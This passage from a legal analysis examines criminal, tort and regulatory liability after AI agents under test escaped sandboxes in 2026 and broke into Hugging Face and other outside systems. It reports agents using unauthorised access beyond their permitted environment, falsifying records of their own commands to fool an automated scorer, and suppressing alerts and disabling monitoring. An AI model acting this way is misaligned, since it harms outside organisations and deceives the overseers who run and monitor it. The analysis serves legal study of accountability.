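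The UK Act has the same gap. Under section 1, a person need not have a particular computer in mind, but the access they intend must be unauthorised, and an evaluator intends only access that it has the power to authorise. A separate offence, section 3A, covers supplying a program believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer misuse offence. It would be hard to apply to a developer that lends an unfiltered model to an evaluator, because the evaluator would not be planning an offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) raises the question of whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be a crime. Parliament would have to create that offence and define "release" carefully, because a sandbox is meant to prevent release.

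### Whether earlier warnings supply the intent

OpenAI arguably had plenty of warning. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites the ExploitGym paper from May 2026, which had co-authors from OpenAI. In its experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. OpenAI then had its own warnings in May and June, before it restarted the tests in July with the same kind of connection.

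Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) accepts that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis of an otherwise unexpected intrusion. It also raises wilful blindness, which lets a court treat someone as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided confirming. Under the Supreme Court's demanding test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

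OpenAI's conduct does not fit that test well. Its responders investigated the July outage and rebuilt Artifactory before restarting. The repair was inadequate, but a company that wanted to stay ignorant is unlikely to have looked for the flaw. The 90 disallowed flags are also weak evidence, because the model was still attacking a practice program when it exploited the wrong weakness.

The knowledge was also spread across the company, and the leaders who handled the July incident lacked part of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew, but other courts have been reluctant to establish a guilty mind this way.

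A prosecutor could instead use statistics to argue intent, but being almost certain that *someone* will suffer does not usually amount to intending it. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, so anyone who repeated those runs without fixing the environments could expect about six more, and would be almost certain to cause at least one. A carmaker likewise knows that some of its cars will kill people, but this does not usually mean that it intends the deaths. In civil cases, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, limits this kind of intent to harm that is nearly certain to reach a particular person or a small, localised group.

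Earlier warnings are therefore good evidence of carelessness or recklessness but poor evidence of intentional access. There would be stronger evidence of intent if staff saw an agent inside an outsider's system and chose to let it continue, because they would then know that the access was unauthorised. Nothing published shows that this happened in 2026.

### Prosecutors' policy and the Act's civil claim

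The US Department of Justice's May 2022 policy on the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* gives federal prosecutors a further reason to hesitate before charging a company that believed its test was offline. Under the policy, they do not charge unauthorised access unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised, and such a company did not know them.

Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research. To qualify, the defendant must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that class of device or service safer. Using a sandbox is evidence that the test was designed to avoid harm. But the agents did not enter Hugging Face to improve its security, so that kind of intrusion falls outside the definition even though the test itself was security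 research. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights and does not bind private plaintiffs.

Prosecutors may become less hesitant to bring charges, because an executive order in June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to gain illegal access to computers. The order did not change the elements of the offence.

An outsider can sue under the same Act. The plaintiff must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts, so a company like Hugging Face could probably meet the threshold with its repair bills alone. The plaintiff has two years to sue and needs to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities. But the plaintiff must still prove a violation, which raises the problem of intent again. The Act also bars claims for negligent software design, which rules out the most natural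 complaint about a badly built sandbox. An outsider who wants compensation is better off suing under ordinary negligence law.

### Negligence

A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

**Duty.** People who create a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe a duty to those they might foreseeably hurt. The main recent guidance in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, barristers and academics. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the panel's view that makers of general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for uses they could not foresee. This probably does little to protect a developer running a hacking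 test, because the developer knows what the test is for and may have switched off the model's filters itself.

**Breach.** American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge's owner should have kept someone on board. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the resulting loss, then leaving out the precaution is negligent when:

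B < P × L

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator can test a sandbox's connections for $300 of an engineer's time. Without the test, one environment in 200 has an open connection that nobody intended. One open environment in ten leads to a break-in, and the average break-in costs outsiders $2 million. The expected loss is:

1/200 × 1/10 × $2,000,000 = $1,000

If the check finds nine out of ten open connections, it prevents $900 of expected harm for $300, so skipping it is negligent. Hiring a specialist for $20,000 to look for the remaining open connections would prevent at most the other $100 of expected harm, so the formula does not require it. If the evaluator used the same sandbox to test a more capable model that could do $500 million of damage, the remaining expected harm would be $25,000, and the evaluator should hire the specialist.

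The calculation is rough, since nobody knew *P* before these incidents, but the check is so cheap that precision hardly matters. With a $2 million loss, a $300 check is worthwhile if it prevents even one break-in per 6,667 environments. English judges do not normally use the formula, but they weigh the same factors, and under the Compensation Act 2006 they may also consider whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. That would help an evaluator defend running the test, but would not help much in defending the failure to check the connection.

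Common practice, such as turning off cyber classifiers, is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most other owners did the same, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Axios notes that plaintiffs have a harder case to make while norms for AI safety are still emerging. Later plaintiffs can compare a test with the rules that Anthropic issued in August 2026.

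Foreseeability is also easier to prove now. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* makes this point about repeated incidents generally, and Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation to find it harder to plead ignorance. A court must judge each tester by what was known at the time, so the open connection in Irregular's environments is easier to excuse than the same mistake would be after the summer's disclosures.

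**Causation.** The plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. With AI, the parties can sometimes test this by experiment. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the panel expects experts to vary prompts and compare the results. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment for AISI, in which a direct instruction not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5. Because a court needs only a probability above one half, this result is decent evidence that a clear prohibition would have prevented the attack.

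A defendant may argue that the agent's decision caused the harm, rather than the defendant's own carelessness. When a criminal misuses a product, the criminal's choice usually relieves the manufacturer of liability. But the UK panel, in a statement that does not bind judges, takes the view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that developers are more likely to be liable as systems become more autonomous.

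California has gone further by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. AB 316 would therefore stop OpenAI from arguing that it isn't liable because the model acted autonomously, but OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have predicted such a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The court would then have to consider the warnings from May and June when deciding whether the harm was foreseeable.

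A victim's carelessness can reduce the damages. Agents used credentials that people had left exposed online, and some targets in the cases Anthropic disclosed had weak passwords. Such carelessness would rarely excuse a defendant entirely, because a sandbox is also meant to prevent intrusions.

**Damage.** Many claims could fail on this element. Courts in both countries are reluctant to compensate financial loss in negligence without injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income because of a huge leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. It is unsettled whether that counts as property damage or only as expense, and the answer could vary from state to state. A company has a better claim if an agent altered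 its database than if the agent only read its files. A near miss gives no claim in negligence, however careless the test, so the Philadelphia police could not recover anything for a false tip that went to spam unless it caused them some loss.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it was careful. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the owner liable although he had not been careless himself. The rule applies to someone who uses land in an unusual way by bringing onto it something likely to do harm if it escapes.

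This rule's resemblance to a sandbox escape is mostly in the vocabulary. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and confirmed that it protects rights in land. Hugging Face's complaint would be about data and computer systems. English product liability law is not much help either. Mills & Reeve explain that it applies to tangible goods and that the UK panel expects most AI software to fall outside it.

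Many American courts apply a broader rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

Capability tests easily meet the second condition, because few organisations run advanced hacking models with their filters off. They arguably meet the first too, because care may not remove the risk. OpenAI's models have found ways out of hardened virtual machines. Under strict liability, outsiders would not have to prove what went wrong inside a system whose records belong to the tester. Strict liability would also make the tester consider possible harm to strangers when deciding whether to run a test at all, whereas negligence mostly affects how carefully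 the tester runs it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

The objections are stronger under current law. None of the known incidents caused physical injury, and Anthropic's rate of break-ins is low compared with the dangers of blasting. Reasonable care would have prevented most of the incidents. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway car, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. The same reasoning applies to an internet connection that nobody checked. Calo expects courts to avoid strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful, and tests that reveal dangerous abilities are among the more useful kinds of AI work.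 If tests carried strict liability and releases did not, a developer might save money by testing less.

A court would have the best reason to apply strict liability if an agent escaped from a disconnected, well-maintained system and caused physical damage.

### Contractors, co-defendants and suppliers

A company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence. It is still liable for its own negligence, such as choosing the contractor carelessly or giving it dangerous instructions. The contractor rule would give Anthropic limited protection, because Anthropic wrote the prompt that falsely told its models they were offline. OpenAI has a better argument that this rule covers the tests Irregular ran for it, although OpenAI supplied the model.

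Some duties stay with a company even if it hires someone else to carry them out. American courts recognise such non-delegable duties for work with special or inherent dangers, and a plaintiff would argue that attacking computers with an unfiltered model is that kind of work. English law is less favourable to claimants who have no existing relationship with the company. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the example of a hospital's duty to its patients, which could make it liable for harm done by an AI system even if the hospital was not negligent itself. That duty comes from an existing relationship, which the owner of a random website does not have with AISI or Anthropic. A company also cannot be vicariously liable for a model, as an employer is for an employee, because a model is not a legal person.

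In California, when two organisations negligently cause the same loss, the outsider can generally collect all of its economic loss from either one. If the loss is $1 million and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the environment supplier 40%, the developer may have to pay the whole sum and then claim $400,000 from the supplier. This claim is called contribution, and in England the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 provides for it. If the supplier has no money, the developer bears the full cost, so large developers have a reason to check small suppliers' work.

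The companies can agree to split losses differently by including an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, or a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other. The UK panel expects contracts to be the main way of allocating losses within an AI supply chain. An outsider that has not signed the contract can still sue whoever harmed it. None of the contracts behind the 2026 tests is public, so it is unknown what, if anything, Irregular would owe Anthropic for the open connection. Lowenstein Sandler also advises companies to check whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of an incident that starts in the supplier's systems and reaches theirs.

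Claims against a general software supplier look weaker. JFrog's Artifactory contained the flaws that OpenAI's agents used, but OpenAI controlled the software's connections. OpenAI's claim would depend mainly on its contract with JFrog, and business software licences usually limit such claims. Hugging Face has no known contract with JFrog over that copy of Artifactory and would face the rule against recovering purely financial loss. A new EU directive will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but it gives a right to compensation to individuals, not companies.

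### The three kinds of failure compared

Lowenstein Sandler rightly suggests treating the three failures as separate problems that carry different liability. The differences are mostly about negligence, since the public facts don't show intent in any of them.

In the OpenAI escape, the company can argue that it built a barrier and that nobody knew about the flaws. Those arguments are good for the first time agents got online but much weaker for July, because OpenAI already knew that agents had reached the internet through the same service. A plaintiff would argue that the restart on 7 July was the negligent act, and would not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaw.

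Breach of duty is easiest to show for the misconfiguration in Irregular's environments. A quick connection check would have found the problem, and a court might infer carelessness from the open connection alone. In comments to Axios, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made a similar argument about a self-driving car that runs a red light. Deciding whom to blame is also hardest in this case, because neither company has explained who was supposed to check the connection. An outsider could sue both companies and leave them to argue over how to divide the liability.

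AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, turned off their filters and set no rules for their use of the internet, so it cannot claim that the connection was an accident. But granting access does not by itself show that AISI intended a break-in. AISI also knows of no real-world harm, so the decision that most exposes it to liability may not support a negligence claim. GitHub confirmed that the agent had broken its terms of use, which makes a contract claim possible in principle, but a court would first have to decide whether an agent that opens an account can bind the institute to GitHub's terms.

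### Whether a government evaluator is exposed

AISI is part of a UK government department, and an English court could hear a negligence claim against it. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' torts in much the same way as a private employer. The Crown is generally immune from criminal prosecution unless a statute provides otherwise, but individual officials are not. The Computer Misuse Act makes an exception for conduct that other legislation authorises, but AISI has no statute of its own to rely on. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the authorised work of US law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which would cover neither AISI nor CAISI.

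An American harmed by a British government test would also have to overcome the UK's immunity as a foreign state to sue in a US court, and might do better to sue in England.

If CAISI harmed an outsider in the United States, the victim would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act allows claims for negligence but not strict liability, and it does not cover negligence by independent contractors. It also bars claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. CAISI could argue that letting an agent online was such a decision because it meant weighing realism against risk. That argument would be much weaker if staff had forgotten to check a setting, so a government evaluator might be less likely to be held liable for opening a connection deliberately than for leaving one open by mistake.

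## State investigations and California's suit against OpenAI

An outsider who sues over a failed test usually has to show its own loss, but a state attorney general can ask a court to stop a dangerous or deceptive practice without showing one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used that power on 16 November 2026 to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

### From a demand for records to lawsuits

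In August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition that demanded records from OpenAI and asked about unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures. Forkast lists 15 other states in the coalition, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. The coalition warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to preserve documents. States usually send such a warning when they are considering a lawsuit. The warning was useful here because much of the evidence is in logs and transcripts that a company might otherwise delete.

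OpenAI was testing the experimental model in an environment meant to be isolated, as City & State PA (2026) reported, but Pennsylvania's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released". The difference matters legally because consumer protection law mostly deals with what companies sell, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that was not for sale.

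On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Six of them had joined the August demand. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children, and cite the Hugging Face attack as further evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were unfounded. Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, a month before California sued.

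The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An FTC official called this the first formal US enforcement action over runaway AI agents, according to a Reuters report relayed in IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026). An investigation does not mean the FTC has found a violation.

California already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in October 2025 after securing concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The binding agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging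 Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying Politico's reporting.

California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. He sued 47 days later. That is quick for a case this technical, and it suggests that the state relied heavily on what OpenAI had already published. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

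The suit gives California stronger powers to gather evidence, since each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The state could find out, for example, why OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop.

### The allegations and OpenAI's own account

California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". No court has tested these allegations, but OpenAI has confirmed many of the underlying facts:

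| California's allegation | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" | Agents got online through a shared package proxy that had its own internet access, partly by using flaws that nobody knew about |
| OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards | It switched off hacking filters to measure what the models could do |
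| OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | Staff noticed misuse of the proxy in May, June and early July, then rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face |
| OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled and monitored its tests | Its monitoring concentrated on models its staff used and on its most advanced training runs |

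The two sides agree on most of the facts in the first two rows but disagree on whether OpenAI acted reasonably. Turning off filters is common in hacking tests, so California's stronger argument is that OpenAI turned them off while the agents shared a service that could reach the internet.

OpenAI rebuilt the proxy in July, so "ignored or missed" does not quite describe the warnings. Restarting the tests afterwards is more damaging to the company than any missed signal.

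OpenAI's published timeline contradicts the complaint on the fourth point, since Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the break-in. California may be relying on something OpenAI told the state's investigators. If not, this is a mistake that OpenAI's lawyers will point out. Doing so would help them little, because OpenAI still took nine days to link the attack to its own agents.

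California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control, because an agent that leaves a forbidden note for another agent might count the same as one that breaks into a company. The gap would support a claim of deception if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete.

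Some of the other incidents appear serious. The state refers to attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. A private suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), mentions unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

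### What California must prove about unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue, but the attorney general need not show that anyone did. A judge rather than a jury normally decides these cases.

To prove a fraudulent practice, California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. It needs specific statements to compare with what OpenAI was doing when it made them. A promise that staff monitor every hacking test would be easy to check, whereas "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be false.

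OpenAI's admission that its monitoring was concentrated elsewhere helps the state argue that the company's earlier assurances were false when it gave them. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure is good evidence of a continuing danger, but it does not show that the assurances were false at the time.

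California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The company's Preparedness Framework may not support that allegation, because its requirement for safeguards during development did not yet apply to hacking ability. If so, the state would need to find another policy that covered the July tests.

OpenAI may argue that statements about its research are not advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a similar claim proceed over Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made those statements to customers to protect its sales, though they were not about its shoes. California could argue that OpenAI also describes its testing to protect its sales.

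The state can prove an unfair practice without showing that OpenAI made a false statement. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. OpenAI can argue that it is useful to know what its models can do before it sells them. California can reply that a test isolated from the internet would have shown most of this without endangering Hugging Face.

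An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. The hacking statutes are a poor fit because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion, so California may have to rely on another law, such as its public nuisance law.

### Whether a test can be a public nuisance

A public nuisance harms health, obstructs the use of property or otherwise interferes with the enjoyment of life or property, and it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have caused or helped to cause it. Traditional examples include blocked roads and polluted rivers.

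The best precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). A California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous, and the companies had to help pay for its removal. Causation is simpler in the OpenAI case because OpenAI ran the agents itself, while the paint passed through shops, builders and homeowners before it harmed anyone. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

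California will find it harder to show that the tests harmed the public at large. Lead paint was in many homes, while the known victims of OpenAI's agents are a limited number of organisations. Xinhua reported that agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face and no other public models or datasets. OpenAI can argue that each victim has a private dispute with it. California answers that anyone with an internet-connected device could be next, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

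That argument depends on future harm, which courts treat cautiously. In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), neighbours of an airport's fuel tanks lost their private nuisance claim because fear of a future explosion was not enough. California can distinguish that case because OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside systems, and more than 80 losses of control would suggest they could do so again. But if most of those incidents stayed inside OpenAI's network, they would be weaker evidence of a danger to the public.

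The state does not have to prove OpenAI's motives. Bonta wrote on 22 November that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That accusation may affect the size of any penalty, but a company that valued safety highly and still ran a dangerous test could be liable for the same nuisance.

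### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says that since the attack it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It argues that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

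The independent report, by METR and Redwood Research, does not answer California's main charge, because it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI is right that others, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, had similar failures. METR has testified to Congress that many advanced AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in the prompt, to keep test models under control (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This testimony and the other companies' failures may help OpenAI argue that its practices were normal, but normal practice is not a defence to deception or nuisance. There were also reasons to sue OpenAI first. Its known attack was larger than the others, with hundreds of agents involved, and the company had several warnings beforehand.

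The improvements could help OpenAI more in opposing an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, because courts do not usually issue one over past conduct that is unlikely to recur. OpenAI has redesigned its test environment and stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. California can respond that an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, after the redesign had begun, and that OpenAI could reverse a voluntary change.

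OpenAI has made these points in press statements. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and by early December no formal answer or ruling appeared to be public.

### What a court could order

California wants orders that would end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also asks for civil penalties, restitution and the profits OpenAI made from those practices.

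The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. California has sued two bodies, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group, so the maximum is:

$2,500 × number of violations × 2

The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $400,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counts, it is $3.5 million. If the judge counts a misleading statement once for each of a million customers who received it, the maximum is $5 billion. Courts have counted deceptive communications individually. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the isolation failures.

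Hugging Face is unlikely to recover its repair costs through restitution. Restitution returns money that a defendant obtained from people, and OpenAI obtained none from Hugging Face through the attack. OpenAI's profits from the test are also hard to calculate, because a hacking test earns nothing directly and OpenAI uses the results in products it sells later.

The order on testing matters more for other people's safety than the money does. It could require OpenAI to check before each high-risk test that no permitted service offers an indirect path to the internet, to use a monitor that can stop a run, and to tell the state promptly when an agent reaches an outsider. A judge could also appoint someone to inspect the work. OpenAI has already adopted some of these measures, but an order would prohibit it from dropping them. Each intentional violation of such an injunction can cost up to $6,000.

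An order requiring "adequate safeguards" would be too vague to enforce, and one naming particular software could soon be out of date. A better order would specify the result, such as no test agent contacting an outside system without written approval, and let OpenAI choose how to achieve it. It should also keep sealed tests fairly easy to run, so that OpenAI has no reason to test less.

### Enforcement against the other organisations

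Anthropic is part of the FTC's investigation, and California says it is monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. Bonta has warned that any developer may face legal consequences if it cannot ensure its models do not launch or assist cyberattacks. But his suit names only OpenAI, as do the eight state suits from October.

In the broader private suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They want an injunction rather than damages. They cite Anthropic's warning, in its share registration documents, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This supports their request because courts are more willing to prevent a harm that money could not repair. Unlike Bonta, the groups must first show that they lost money or property because of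 the companies' conduct.

None of these suits names Irregular or AISI. California would struggle to apply a law about business practices to AISI, which is a foreign government body that sells nothing and could also claim immunity. Irregular has no such immunity, but it made its assurances mainly to the developers that hired it, so a claim that it deceived the public would be weak. Any other claim would depend on whether Irregular was supposed to close the internet connection.

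## What AI and data breach laws require of tests and incident reports

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a law requiring AI developers to report certain serious incidents, but state officials concluded that it did not apply to the attack. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's rules are written mainly for models already on the market. None of these laws clearly requires developers to isolate their tests.

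| Law | Does it cover a model still in testing? | Does it require isolation? | Who must hear of a failure, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, if its training used enough computing power | Only if the developer's own published framework promises it | A state emergency office, within 15 days, but few failures count |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | A new state office, within 72 hours |
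| EU AI Act | Doubtful before the model is on the market | Not expressly; a voluntary code mentions sandboxes | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Data breach laws | Irrelevant, because the duty depends on whose data was exposed | No | Regulators and the people affected, usually within 72 hours in the EU or 30 days in California |

### What counts as an incident in California

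SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later rounds of training towards that total and does not require a model to be on sale. The law therefore covers an unreleased research model like the one that led the attack, but not Irregular or AISI, because neither trains frontier models.

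A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four things:

| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission | "death or bodily injury" |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
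| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "death or bodily injury" |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The second category includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The attack on Hugging Face was that kind of event, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

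The evaluation exception is in the fourth category, which counts deception only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The law's fourth category of incident requires no harm, and the exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception. An evaluator who told a model to try to fool its monitors could rely on that exception. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known weaknesses in software, and a hacking test that goes wrong is not exempt just because it is a test. KQED incorrectly reported that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

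KQED's conclusion could still be right for a different reason. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with each part of the fourth category. They thought the exception arguably did not apply, but were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because little was public about whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.

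The evidence of deception is now stronger because METR's investigators found agents falsifying records of their own commands, apparently to fool the automated scorer. But a scorer may not count as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", and OpenAI reports that the logs its monitors use were intact.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries far removed from the mass harm in the statute. A reasonable counterargument is that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company is better evidence about the danger of a large cyberattack than a test score would be. But under the law, the developer makes the first judgement, and it has little reason to argue that its own model has made a catastrophe more likely.

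California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed with the narrow reading. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The narrowness was partly deliberate, since changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

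### Deadlines and internal use

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The ordinary report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must produce its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027.

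Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. The office has to review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's.

SB 53 requires more of large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law does not define internal use, so it is unclear whether developers must assess the risk of hacking tests or only of ordinary use by staff.

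These provisions don't specify how to isolate a test. A company that promises offline testing in its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to use only "appropriate safeguards", so the law gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

Under SB 53, lending a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not first have to publish the transparency report required for a new release. This makes outside testing easier, but a model can then reach an evaluator's machines before the public knows it exists.

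### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states.

The main difference is how soon a developer must report. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours, which can start before the developer has decided that a critical safety incident occurred. The period starts once the developer knows facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

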